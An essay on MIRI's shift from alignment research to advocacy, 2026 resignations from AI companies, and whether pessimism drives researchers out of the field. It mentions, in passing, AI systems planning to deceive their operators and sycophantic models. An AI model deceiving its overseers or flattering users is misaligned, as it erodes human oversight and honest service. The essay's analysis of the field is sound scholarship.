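MIRI's strategy documents don't give the number of researchers before and after the change. The team was largest in 2020, but MIRI's account of that year doesn't include a headcount. A forum user named Roko put the payroll at 11 people at the end of 2022, presumably including non-researchers. The 2025 field count listed 10 people on MIRI's closed technical side and 5 on its advocacy side. By December 2025 the communications team alone had about seven full-time employees, counting Yudkowsky and Soares, so the advocacy figure was either out of date or too low.

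MIRI's spending, a rough measure of its size, peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, fell to $5.4 million in 2022 and was on course to reach about $7.1 million in 2025. By then it was spending nearly as much as during its research push, but most of the money was going to other work.

The agent foundations group was the largest identifiable part of the alignment research that remained at MIRI after 2020. Its results included Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which try to explain the boundary between an agent and its surroundings that older models take as given. In June 2024 MIRI announced that it would part with the group at the end of the month because Yudkowsky and Soares, who had originally set up and sponsored it, had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time (MIRI 2024). MIRI had considered giving the group a new focus or letting it raise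 its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but rejected both options.

Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI seeking funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had lost much of his research time that year to the discussions that led to the decision, and then to grant and job applications. He still intended to continue his research, and several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to keep doing roughly the same work. His main question was under what conditions an AI that can modify itself or build a successor will preserve the properties that make it safe. He also wanted to publish more, because secret research at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out, and he suspected that the lack of outside feedback had slowed the work down.

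The former members found it hard to replace MIRI. A discussion of the announcement, titled *MIRI updates*, describes an attempt to set up a new organisation, AFFINE, for several of them, which received only a relatively small amount of money. The organiser at first thought MIRI was making a serious mistake, but after talking with the team he decided that its members would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work.

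In 2026 some of the group reunited at Resolution, a large new alignment nonprofit. Its first researchers came from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from the research group Timaeus. Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists the team's five members as himself, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni, and describes their work as a continuation of MIRI's.

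The table lists seven former or present MIRI researchers whose later work is known.

| Researcher | Work at MIRI | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Cofounder, senior researcher | Chairs MIRI's board, campaigns for a halt |
| Nate Soares | Senior researcher, executive director | President of MIRI, campaigns for a halt |
| Peter Barnett | Researcher | Technical governance at MIRI |
| Jeremy Gillen | Researcher | Agent foundations at Resolution |
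| Abram Demski | Agent foundations | Independent research, then Resolution |
| Scott Garrabrant | Agent foundations | Independent research, then Resolution |
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment researcher | Alignment research at Anthropic |

Three of the seven stopped doing technical alignment research and four continued. These seven are only the people who can be traced in the documents, and most of the researchers who left around 2020 "for different work" are missing, so the proportion is weak evidence about MIRI's staff as a whole.

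Barnett and Gillen can be compared unusually directly because they wrote a report together as MIRI researchers. It argued that, without fundamental advances, training powerful AI will by default lead to misalignment and catastrophe. Barnett then went into governance and Gillen into agent foundations. Gillen thinks that his own work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally ranks efforts to delay it above technical research. He does the research anyway because he sees value in gradually building the knowledge that alignment needs. He shares MIRI's priorities, but a survey of technical researchers should still include him.

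MIRI also hired Scher and Joe Collman from outside for its governance team, after both had done independent research. Scher had worked on interpretability and on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. His move took him out of technical alignment work, as Barnett's did, though he had never done that work at MIRI. A list of the people who left MIRI's own alignment projects would therefore understate the effect of its change of strategy on the field.

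### Objections and MIRI's replies

The first objection appeared in a footnote to the January 2024 announcement. A MIRI staff member agreed that a push on communications and policy could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage over the medium to long term. The staff member expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from substantial regulation within one to three years. They thought MIRI could perhaps uniquely contribute stronger technical arguments for government advisers, regulators and companies, backed by experiments where possible.

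The dissenter wanted MIRI to keep its research staff and hire more experimenters, but to direct more of their work towards safety standards and ways for regulators to measure compliance. MIRI adopted part of this when it set up the technical governance team, but not the rest, since Duleba's plan puts politicians and the public ahead of the scientific community.

Several people asked what purpose a halt would serve if MIRI stopped supporting the research that the extra time was meant for. One participant in the *MIRI updates* discussion was surprised that MIRI wouldn't at least let the agent foundations group raise money under its legal umbrella. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding it. The staff member still thought it was good that the research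 existed. Yudkowsky and Soares would use a halt mainly to make people smarter before anyone attempts alignment. The first participant had anticipated this answer and argued that the smarter people should inherit as much relevant earlier work as possible. Another participant saw little point in delaying AI by a year in which nobody did useful alignment research.

Another commenter predicted that MIRI would fail to gain much political influence but succeed in discouraging technical research. MIRI had founded agent foundations as a field, so its judgement carried unusual weight there. A researcher sympathetic to this kind of theory wrote that many people had taken MIRI to be saying that every similar approach was hopeless. In another exchange, someone argued that such research wasn't worth funding, citing MIRI's refusal to keep funding its own old research when it had money in the bank. His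 opponent accepted the judgement about MIRI's own projects but objected to extending it to other theories.

These exchanges show that some people took MIRI's decision as a reason to think less of the research, but not how many changed their plans. The field as a whole kept growing, and if the 2025 count is right, the number of technical researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025, so any discouragement was too weak to stop the growth. It could still have damaged agent foundations, which is a small part of the field and had lost its main employer. MIRI's general defence was that it was being honest. Bourgon considered honest communication a good default, and MIRI had warned against both giving up and cheering oneself up with optimistic assumptions.

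Supporters as well as critics doubted MIRI's ability to do politics. One supporter of the new strategy wondered whether people MIRI had hired for their technical knowledge and their hope of solving alignment could become good at outreach. Another commenter asked how posts on a specialist forum would convince decision-makers. MIRI responded mostly by hiring, making the growth of its communications team a major focus for 2024, and the book took its argument well beyond the forum. MIRI's status as a US charity limits its political work, so it cooperates with organisations that can do more advocacy.

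A more serious criticism concerned MIRI's standing among AI researchers. The commenter who saw little point in a year's delay without research thought that MIRI neglected its best-informed opponents, and that AI companies would find capable technical witnesses to testify against a shutdown in Congress. If AI researchers regarded MIRI as discredited, a US shutdown might also lead many of them to take jobs in countries that kept developing AI. Another participant replied that policymakers have different questions from forum regulars, and that MIRI should prioritize influential newcomers over its old critics. Both may be right, because an argument that persuades a senator in private could still fail at a hearing where an AI scientist contradicts it.

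The results so far are hard to judge, and most of the evidence comes from MIRI itself. At the end of 2025 it reported that its conversations with policymakers were more productive than a year earlier, and that several members of Congress had told it the book had influenced their thinking. Bourgon testified before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons the same month. MIRI said it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence, and that world leaders were still a long way from coordinating a response.

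## Individual departures, and whether pessimism caused them

Yudkowsky and Soares explained over several years why they had given up alignment research. Most people who leave write one post about it or nothing, and news reports tend to present them all as safety researchers who quit because AI might kill everyone. The argument that departures cancel the field's upward bias depends specifically on pessimistic exits, in which people give up alignment research because they think it is nearly hopeless. Hardly any of the several people who resigned very publicly in 2026 fit that description.

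### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation got the most attention. He left Anthropic in September, writing that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes him as a pretraining researcher. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and improving it makes models more capable. Coxon did not work on alignment, so his resignation did not reduce the number of alignment researchers.

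Before he left, Jacob Coxon considered a safety role at Anthropic, but even that "felt like being complicit in the race", according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* In November he told the news agency AFP that he would ideally do safety research but didn't think there was enough time for it, and that AI was now a political problem and not a technical one. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) carried the interview. Coxon was never in the safety field, although he reasoned as a researcher leaving it out of pessimism would.

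A survey of alignment researchers would leave out Coxon, just as it would leave out someone who quit after a year, but he wouldn't appear in a count of departures either. Worry probably draws people into the field up to a point, but someone who is worried enough may decide that the research can't finish in time and never start. If many people think as Coxon does, self-selection raises the field's estimates by less than it would if people became steadily more likely to join as their p(doom) rose.

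Coxon's next job is uncertain. In the English version of the AFP interview, he plans to work for a nonprofit, perhaps in AI safety research. In the French version, published by Boursorama as *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), he may do foresight research, the study of possible futures.

Bilal Chughtai is a better candidate. He was a research engineer working on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind until July 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026). In mid-September he wrote that "we are not on track to solve alignment in time", because AI's abilities were improving much faster than anyone's understanding of how to align it. In the same post, which Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post* quotes at length, he was optimistic that people could navigate AI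 safely if the companies coordinated instead of racing. He then joined the nonprofit BlueDot Impact to train people from various professions in AI safety, as Vesti.bg's *„Игра с човешки животи“* reported from his LinkedIn profile.

Chughtai might well have stayed if he had thought alignment was on schedule. But "not on track" is weaker than "almost no chance". Someone who thinks a project is running late can ask for more time or more workers, and Chughtai seems to want both. He would have little reason to train people for research he thought was nearly hopeless, although some of his students may go into policy. His post also appeared two months after he left, so it is better evidence of what he believed in September than of why he gave notice. Pessimism about the pace of alignment research probably contributed to his decision, but his departure doesn't clearly meet the definition of a pessimistic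 exit.

*'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that his colleague Josh Engels also resigned and warned that advanced AI could cause serious harm within five years. We can't tell from this forecast what he thinks of alignment research.

Alex Turner did alignment research at Google DeepMind, but he left for a reason unrelated to the field's prospects. After federal agents killed two people in January 2026, he tried to get Google to stop selling cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security. His campaign grew to oppose a Pentagon contract that put no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner recounts sending DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page counterproposal and urging Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to use his influence. Google signed anyway, and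 Turner left on 9 June. He is now an independent alignment researcher.

In October Turner told a conference in India that the chance of disaster was about one in three. NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* reported this as the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years. NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026), covering the same session, reported it as the chance of extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation, with no deadline. Turner called the figure an intuitive judgement and said he still thought trustworthy AI was a solvable scientific problem, so it would be odd to count him among people who had lost hope in research.

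David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI, wrote the safety reports for 12 of its launches. These reports describe how a company tested a model and what risks remain, so writing them is safety work but not alignment research. In an Atlantic essay on 3 October, he blamed the company's culture, in which launches follow one another too quickly for people to be careful. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he wants AI companies to have the layered precautions of nuclear plants and busy airports. He also wants a new science of keeping autonomous AI agents under control, which suggests he hasn't given up on research.

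The most recent account is *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on 26 November, in which Zarkesh (2026) explains why he had left Anthropic about three months earlier. He had worked on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and then led a team that built tools for the company's researchers. He was no longer confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. He thinks employees who believe Anthropic is more responsible than its rivals find it easy to justify compromises that keep it ahead of them. He is criticizing the company's strategy, and he too worked outside alignment.

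The table also includes Geoffrey Irving, who left the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2026.

| Person | Role | Stated reason for leaving | Stated estimate | Next work | Pessimistic exit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining, OpenAI then Anthropic | Companies are racing to superintelligence | No number of his own | Plans nonprofit work | No, wasn't in alignment |
| Bilal Chughtai | Alignment, Google DeepMind | Alignment not on track, companies racing | No number | Training people at BlueDot Impact | Possibly |
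| Josh Engels | Researcher, Google DeepMind | Pace of AI and its risks | Serious harm possible within five years | Not stated | Unclear |
| Alex Turner | Alignment, Google DeepMind | Google's Pentagon contract | About one in three | Independent alignment research | No |
| David Robinson | Safety reports, OpenAI | Careless company culture | No number | Not stated | No |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Reinforcement learning and research tools, Anthropic | Doubts that Anthropic does good | No number | Not stated | No |
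| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist, AISI | Family | About 50% | Chief scientist, Resolution | No |

Coxon, Turner, Robinson and Zarkesh all objected mainly to how AI companies behave. A researcher who thinks her employer is reckless but her research is promising has a reason to do the same research somewhere else, as Turner has. Alignment researchers who distrust the companies therefore change employers, and leave the field only if nobody else will pay for their work. Finding other funding has probably become easier since Resolution received its $160 million grant.

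### Earlier leavers

Some people who left before 2026 fit the description better, but their departures got less publicity. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent about seven years at MIRI and then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes genetic technologies that could let parents have healthier and more intelligent children. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he considers alignment extremely hard and hopes that smarter people would have a better chance of solving it. He probably left out of pessimism, and he moved into another technical field rather than politics.

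Thomas Larsen did alignment research, partly at MIRI, before he founded the Center for AI Policy, which pushed for AI legislation in Washington. He and his co-authors had argued for such a move in their 2022 proposal on buying time. If Larsen followed his own argument, he left because he expected to do more good in policy, which he could believe without thinking the research was nearly hopeless.

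Connor Leahy co-founded the London company Conjecture in 2022 to work on alignment, and he has become a prominent campaigner against the race to superintelligence. He is clearly pessimistic about AI, but he ran the company and campaigned at the same time, so there is no single departure that his pessimism could have caused.

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Mint describes him as a former colleague of Coxon's from the OpenAI safety team, but he worked largely on forecasting and governance, and he now leads a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress. He isn't a clear case, for much the same reasons as Coxon. Coxon met Kokotajlo before resigning, and Kokotajlo reportedly told him he was making the right decision.

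Of these four, Benson-Tilsen probably left technical work because of pessimism, and Larsen may have. Both had worked at MIRI, whose leaders did the same, so nearly all the clear and probable cases come from one small organisation with an unusually bleak view of the problem. These cases are little evidence of whether pessimists leave the company teams and university groups where most alignment researchers work.

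### Pessimists who stayed, returned or joined

The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Within a week Chughtai, who had left alignment research by then, said nearly the same thing about the state of alignment. Hubinger was still running a large part of that research.

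Hubinger and Chughtai might differ in what they think of AI companies or of their own usefulness. Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, while Chughtai described a manic race. The head of a company's alignment research also has more influence over its models than a research engineer does, so the same bleak forecast could be a good reason for one to stay and the other to leave. Either way, believing that alignment is behind schedule wasn't enough to make someone leave.

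Geoffrey Irving's career is harder to classify because he left technical work and came back. When he moved from DeepMind to AISI at the end of 2023, he thought he was setting aside technical safety research to advise policymakers. He believed the research he would have wanted to do belonged mostly inside AI companies, which have better access to the most advanced models. Irving's *Reflections on AISI* (2026) calls this a "bad take", since he found far more room for independent research than he had expected. He decided to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and to start a nonprofit for alignment research. He is now chief scientist of Resolution.

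A survey of technical researchers might have missed Irving in 2024 but would include him now. He left because of his view about where research could happen, and he later changed his mind. Neither his departure nor his return fits the pattern of pessimists leaving for good, although he is one of the most pessimistic people in the field. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, says that people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and calls for a pause now.

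He doesn't expect any single approach to alignment to work, either. This sounds like a reason to leave, but he draws the conclusion that researchers should pursue a portfolio of approaches. Suppose there are ten, each with a 5% chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If the known approaches to AI safety share a weakness, for example because all of them need more time than anyone has, they will tend to fail together. In the extreme case, if each has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is also 5%. Two researchers could agree that every known approach will probably fail but disagree about how far the approaches share a weakness, and so one could find the field well worth working in while the other gave up on it. A researcher who says only that she doubts every existing proposal hasn't said whether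 she thinks the field is hopeless.

Some people enter the field with views much like those of the leavers. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers (2026) reports in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman readily admits a treaty to slow AI would probably achieve far more than better theory, especially in the short term. He founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute anyway, because he thinks everyone is needed to work on the problem.

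Coxon and Tsimerman both rank political action above technical work, but Coxon concluded that he shouldn't start safety research and Tsimerman concluded that he should. Tsimerman's other reason to change fields was that he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. Reporters could as easily have described him as a mathematician leaving a profession that AI was making obsolete.

### Why a list of departures cannot show a rate

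Suppose that 600 people do alignment research and 60 of them think it nearly hopeless. Over some period, a tenth of the pessimists and a tenth of the others leave, so 6 pessimists and 54 others go. The 6 publish warnings, which newspapers report, and the 54 don't publicly explain why they left. A newspaper reader would conclude that every researcher who quits expects a catastrophe, even though pessimism had no effect on anyone's decision.

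Coxon's 2026 post had about 171 million views in less than a week, according to Kiến Thức's *Cựu chuyên gia Anthropic cảnh báo rủi ro AI trước năm 2030*. Public attention to AI risk surged in the following days. In *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say they think AI chief executives' calls for a slowdown then added to the surge. Chughtai had left DeepMind in July, and newspapers reported it in September, when he posted a warning in the week after Coxon's. If he had kept quiet, they might not have reported it at all.

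The coverage mentions people who leave quietly only incidentally. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026), an article about Coxon, quotes another former employee, known as Thariq, who worked on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code until October. He isn't an alignment researcher, and the article covers his departure in half a sentence.

The number of pessimists who stayed is also unknown. Nolan reported that in July more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. Most of them probably don't work on alignment, and people could sign the letter without having a high p(doom). But the signers outnumber the people who resigned with public warnings by more than a hundred to one, so people can clearly be alarmed about AI and keep their jobs.

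Company headcounts don't solve this problem. Anthropic grew from roughly 1,000 employees in November 2024 to about 5,300 when it filed to go public, according to Sukheja, in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*. Two resignations among 5,300 people is a tiny rate, but Coxon and Zarkesh weren't alignment researchers, and neither are most of the other employees. The 2025 count of the field found about 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. If DeepMind's team was still that size in 2026, and Engels did alignment research as Turner and Chughtai did, their three departures took a tenth of the team within a few months.

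Losing a tenth of a team in one summer is a lot, but many employers lose that share of their staff in an ordinary year. It isn't known how many others left DeepMind's team without announcing it, or whether the three were more pessimistic than the rest. Turner's estimate, one in three, is lower than Irving's.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior an employee of an AI company is, the more concerned they are. If pessimists left much faster than optimists, people who had stayed long enough to become senior should, other things being equal, be less worried than newcomers, which is the opposite of what Marks sees. But people probably become more worried as they learn more, and this could hide a steady loss of pessimists. Senior people may also stay because they have more influence. His remark is an impression of company staff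 in general, so it is only weak evidence that pessimistic alignment researchers don't leave faster.

### Stated reasons

Even a complete list of leavers would depend on their own explanations, which can change. In his resignation post, Coxon accused two companies of irresponsibility. According to Infobae, he said on 13 November that a slide from Anthropic's investor presentation had been an important factor in his decision. The slide shows how quickly the company has reduced the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, and Coxon thinks the improvement is speeding up. The published version runs to October, a month after he resigned, so he was presumably thinking of an earlier version or the figures behind it. On 19 November he told AFP that there wasn't enough time for safety research.

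These explanations are consistent with each other, but someone classifying departures would classify his differently depending on which one they used. The September post suggests a quarrel with employers, the slide suggests short timelines, and the AFP interview suggests he had lost hope in research as a solution.

People can also become more convinced of their reasons after they leave. Zarkesh writes that he became much more convinced of some of his reservations during three months of conversations outside Anthropic. A survey that reached him in November would record a firmer view than the one he acted on in August. Researchers who become campaigners may likewise raise their p(doom) because they spend their days explaining why AI is dangerous. Their later estimates would then exaggerate how pessimistic they were when they left, and how much leaving them out affected a survey.

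Observers can also attribute a motive that the person leaving did not state. When Jeff Dean left Google in the summer of 2026 to launch a startup with colleagues, he said the team wanted the fun and freedom of a startup. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) treats his departure as honouring a pledge Dean had signed against autonomous weapons, while acknowledging that no public information links the two. Dean may have had both reasons. Someone listing principled resignations would be tempted to include him, just as someone listing pessimists would be tempted to include everyone who had ever given a high p(doom).

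Money may delay some resignations. Coxon left before he fully owned all his Anthropic shares, and in November the company listed on the stock market at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. His willingness to give up shares makes it more likely that he meant what he wrote. It also suggests that some of his equally worried colleagues stayed because leaving would have cost them a fortune. If they leave once they can sell their shares, many people could resign in 2027 without having changed their views.

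What researchers do after leaving a job is usually better evidence of whether pessimism caused the departure than the reasons they give. Irving gave family reasons, which people often cite when they have others, but he then took a job in alignment research, so he hadn't given up on the field. Turner's independent research is similar evidence against pessimism. Next jobs are less useful evidence about people who leave technical work, because someone who moves to policy may have lost hope in research or may simply have found better work.

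### What a comparison of rates would need

To find out whether pessimists leave more often, survey organisers would have to list everyone doing technical alignment research on a given date. Before any of them decided to leave, the organisers would have to ask each one how likely the research was to succeed in time, which is a different question from their p(doom). They would then have to track everyone for several years, including those who left quietly and those who came back.

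If 12 of 60 pessimists and 54 of 540 others had left by the end, the rates would be 20% and 10%, so pessimists would be leaving twice as often. A single survey of current researchers can't supply these figures. Surveying only leavers would give the share of leavers who are pessimists, which is 18% here (12 of 66) and could easily be mistaken for evidence that pessimists rarely leave.

The organisers would also have to compare people in similar jobs. Researchers in agent foundations tend to be more pessimistic than those who correct the behaviour of existing models, and in 2024 MIRI closed the best-known agent foundations group. A comparison across the whole field would count members of that group as pessimists who left if they failed to find new funding, although some of them wanted to continue. Comparing theorists only with other theorists, and likewise for company staff, would remove part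 of this problem. The pessimists' reasons for leaving would remain uncertain, but a large difference in departure rates between pessimists and others in similar jobs would be hard to explain without their pessimism.

The field is small enough for chance to matter. Suppose only half of the 600 researchers took part and the pattern was the same, with 6 of 30 pessimists and 27 of 270 others leaving. If pessimism made no difference, at least 6 of the 33 leavers would still be pessimists about 9% of the time. The true uncertainty would be larger because people don't decide independently. Coxon consulted Kokotajlo, and friends or teammates may leave together, so several resignations in one year may reflect a single conversation more than a lasting trend.

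No published study appears to have followed alignment researchers in this way. The named cases make it likely that a few people, mostly connected with MIRI, left because they thought the research was nearly hopeless. But these cases don't show that pessimists leave more often than optimists, which the argument about surveys requires.

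## Giving up, and the arguments against it

Researchers who lose hope in alignment and stop all work on AI risk are much harder to trace than those who take up campaigning, who leave a record of articles, interviews and job titles. The best-known argument against stopping came from Yudkowsky, one of the field's most pessimistic members. On 1 April 2022 he announced on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, that MIRI's new strategy was "Death With Dignity".

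### Yudkowsky's case for carrying on

Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was plainly not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. One of his examples was the work of Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher. He thought that, at its current pace, this work might at best let someone warn managers that a new system was possibly planning to deceive its operators. The managers would ask what to do, and nobody would know how to build one that wasn't. With rivals close behind, the managers would carry on. If the more careful companies did stop, he thought, a less careful one would destroy the world about a year later.

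For someone who believes this, doubling humanity's chance of survival only moves it from roughly 0% to roughly 0%, which is hard to find motivating. To address this, Yudkowsky proposed a different goal, which he called dignity and measured in the log odds of survival, the unit used earlier to compare research with campaigning. At very low probabilities, a project that doubles the chance of survival adds one bit of dignity, however small the initial chance.

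Suppose the chance of survival is 0.01%. One bit, a doubling of the odds, raises it to 0.02%, ten bits raise it to about 9%, and three more raise it to about 45%. Many small contributions can therefore raise the chance substantially. Yudkowsky told readers not to count on this. He expected a handful of projects to add a few bits, more bad news to arrive, and everyone to die.

One commenter pointed out that maximising expected log odds can lead people to prefer a worse gamble, as described earlier. Yudkowsky answered that the unit was meant for short-term choices. A gambler who expects many more bets shouldn't stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling his money, because he has a 49% chance of being ruined and unable to place the later bets. Yudkowsky agreed that the probability of survival itself is what counts over the long run.

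In the post he imagined a reader asking whether dignity meant accepting death instead of fighting a hopeless battle. He called this ridiculous, since giving up would not improve humanity's log odds of survival. His deeper reason was that he might be wrong about something fundamental in a way that made the problem easier. People could take advantage of such a surprise only if they were still working, had the resources, and had kept a clear view of the situation. He didn't expect this to happen, because he thought such mistakes usually make a problem harder, as when engineers misunderstand a new kind of rocket and it explodes sooner than they feared.

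Events over the next two years gave this argument modest support. In the post, Yudkowsky had denied that the main problem was getting people to listen. By April 2024, MIRI had more hope that governments would agree to a halt and was campaigning for one. Someone who withdrew in 2022 because Yudkowsky saw no way out would have missed the period when he thought he had found something worth trying. But this was a small surprise and not the miracle he had in mind, because MIRI still expected to fail.

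Yudkowsky also conceded that he was taking some time partly off and trying a little less hard. He said he had fought hardest when survival looked like an even chance, and had burned himself out to some degree. This fits the earlier calculation, in which effort helps most when the odds are near 50%. He thought effort should fall as hope falls, but not to zero.

Yudkowsky was harder on people who keep going by assuming something convenient. A researcher might reason that everyone will die anyway if her scheme can't work, so she may as well assume it will. He thought people rarely stop at one such assumption. If she makes three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, she is planning for a world with a probability of 0.8%. He also thought desperate people who reason this way tend to choose schemes that do harm, and he ruled out lying or breaking ordinary ethical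 rules to improve the odds.

### Which parts were a joke

The post's April 1 date confused people, and Yudkowsky used it deliberately. The last question in the post asks whether it is all an April Fools' joke. He answers that of course it is, then tells the reader to decide which mental world to live in by working out what is true.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, later explained in a comment, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that only the title and the answer to that last question were jokes. The title was a joke because a state of mind isn't an organisational strategy. "0%" loosely meant a very low number, and the pessimism was sincere. MIRI had not decided to give up, and it did not require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's estimate or his way of motivating himself.

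Bensinger had evidence that not everyone at MIRI was as pessimistic as its cofounder, who was writing about dying with dignity. In a survey he had run a year earlier, five MIRI researchers put the risk from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, so three of them thought there was about a one-in-three chance of avoiding disaster. He warned that the five might not be typical of the staff.

He also recalled a Financial Times report that Soares, in 2014, saw only a 5% chance that people would build sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Soares became more hopeful for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, then lost that hope again. Despite the low odds he saw, he spent at least six years after 2014 leading or doing alignment research.

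Some readers wanted to know what other researchers should do if almost every approach was going to fail. One said that the lack of an answer had left people feeling abandoned. Bensinger suggested trying new approaches to alignment, especially ways of making AI systems easier to understand, and building skilled teams that could exploit a breakthrough if one came. He wanted more people to attempt the problem even if they doubted at first that they would succeed. In effect, MIRI's advice in 2022 was to join or stay in alignment research.

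### Playing to one's outs

Jeffrey Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's odds for the sake of argument, along with the goal of improving the log odds of survival. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he objected to the state of mind that "dying with dignity" suggests. A search for the phrase mostly finds terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, and it made him think of someone peaceful who has stopped fighting. He preferred an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which cards, called outs, could still win her the game, and plays as though she will draw one. She knows she will probably lose, but she keeps looking for a way to win until the game ends.

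Ladish also made concessions. He thought the two strategies were identical and only the mindset differed. He was very confident that Yudkowsky's phrase was counterproductive for him but less confident that his own would help others, and he was happy for anyone who found dignity motivating to keep using it. He didn't know of any outs, so he was working on things an out might require.

Playing to outs sounds like the wishful planning that Yudkowsky warned against, and Ladish admitted the risk. To avoid it, a researcher needs to know how many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on what she assumes. If humanity survives only in futures where governments halt AI development, she gives up nothing by planning for a halt, because every other future is lost whatever she does. But if a halt occurs in only a tenth of the futures in which humanity survives, planning solely for a halt ignores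 the other nine tenths.

In the discussion of Ladish's post, several people objected that nobody can list every way of surviving the way a card player can list every card left in the deck. An alignment researcher pursuing the one way she has thought of may wreck several she hasn't. Another commenter pictured a hundred people following the advice without shared leadership and getting in each other's way. Someone who believes that only one way out remains may also feel justified in doing something reckless.

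Ladish called this last worry legitimate but thought that too few people were trying to make good plans. He had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher who had lost some motivation because Yudkowsky kept saying that all plans would fail. Ladish was sure the effect existed but didn't know how large it was. One conversation can't show its size, but it does show that the effect wasn't limited to casual readers of the forum.

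A defender of the dignity framing argued that it might help people choose between two plans that both appear to leave humanity with a 0% chance, when asking which is likelier to work gives no guidance. Ladish's version doesn't address this point. The defender acknowledged that the argument holds only if a person's sense of dignity tracks the log odds.

### What readers said it did to them

The post drew more than 500 comments. One reader said it had brought them to tears. Another wrote that, given how their mind worked, they couldn't face odds like these without feeling terrible. A third expected the post to strongly demotivate some people and psychologically harm others, but still valued Yudkowsky's honesty.

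Other readers reacted in the opposite way. One had assumed that experts had the problem under control. When he learned that they didn't, he set aside four days to see whether he could contribute, probably as a hobby. Another described a somewhat radical reorientation of their life. A MIRI colleague who admired Yudkowsky's thinking said he wouldn't recommend the framing to everyone, because people's minds differ too much. These people chose to comment, and many weren't alignment researchers, so their reactions can't show whether the post drove more people out of the field than it brought in.

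*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short defence of the post, describes withdrawal more directly than Yudkowsky did. A person who cares about survival but sees no decent chance of it might give up alignment research and sink into depression, or take a technology job and spend the salary on short-term pleasures. It offers three ways out. She can change her psychology so that long odds don't discourage her, which is best but rarely works. She can talk herself into more hope, which may distort her other beliefs, because beliefs about AI depend on one another. Or she can change her goal from survival to improving the odds of survival, as Yudkowsky proposed, which also carries some risk, but probably less.

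The same defence holds that people who find the mindset harmful won't use it. This seems too simple. The reader who couldn't separate the odds from the distress had no wish to adopt the mindset, but the forecast still made them feel worse, and people can't just choose to stop believing a forecast.

Another LessWrong writer thought playing to outs does gradual harm. A card player who ignores every hand she can't win still has a life outside the game. Someone who ignores every future that seems lost has to ignore more of them as hope shrinks, and the writer found that this makes life feel narrow and eventually unbearable. Some people respond by deciding that alignment is easy or that powerful AI will never come, and others leave. The writer understood these responses but found that none of them fitted, and had stayed without being able to say exactly why.

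### Burnout

Nobody appears to have measured how common burnout or depression is among alignment researchers. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post guessed that pessimism hurt roughly 10 to 40% of AI researchers pretty badly, but added that they knew little about researchers' mental states. Someone in the field evidently saw a need for support, because they compiled a list of mental-health resources for people troubled by the alignment problem and were still updating it in April 2023, but the list doesn't show how many people use it.

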